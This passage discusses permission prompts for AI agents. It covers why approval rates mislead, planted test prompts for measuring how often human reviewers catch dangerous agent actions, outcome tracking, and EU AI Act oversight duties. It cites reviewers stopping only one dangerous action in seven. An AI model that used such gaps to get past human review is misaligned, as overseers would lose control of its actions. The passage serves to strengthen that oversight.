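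Approval rates cannot show that an action is safe or that users would be happy for it to run without asking them, and refusals are poor evidence that it is harmful. A user's settings may not reflect what they want either. In *Run mode not respected*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user complained that approving a single command had switched on automated review everywhere, because the box for it was already ticked. A respondent conceded that this was not clear enough about consent. It would be a mistake to count that user as having chosen automated review.

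Planted test prompts would measure how often reviewers catch dangerous actions, which approval records don't show. As in Anthropic's study, the product would display a dangerous action that it could not run. Measuring a catch rate near 13.6% to within five percentage points takes about 180 such prompts. They need to be rare, because reviewers who expect a test may read more carefully than usual. Some test prompts should show unusual but harmless actions, to measure how often reviewers refuse good ones.

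Tracking outcomes would let a designer apply the prompt rule using the measured chance and size of the loss instead of guesses. A company could follow a random sample of actions and record which ones users later reversed, which led to complaints or refunds, and how much the repairs cost. The sample should include actions that ran without a prompt, and tracking should last long enough for slow harms to appear. For refused actions, the company could ask users whether they objected to the result, the timing or the agent doing it.

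### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or act as safety components in certain regulated products. An agent that books travel or edits code usually isn't high-risk, but it could be if an employer used it to rank applicants.

Companies that develop high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context in which people use it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those responsible must be able to:

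- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

Article 26 also requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

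Except in that case, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action, so automated review of routine steps may be compatible with it. Adding a permission prompt does not guarantee compliance either. A company would have difficulty showing that human oversight of its high-risk system was effective if reviewers stopped only one dangerous action in seven, as Anthropic's testers did.
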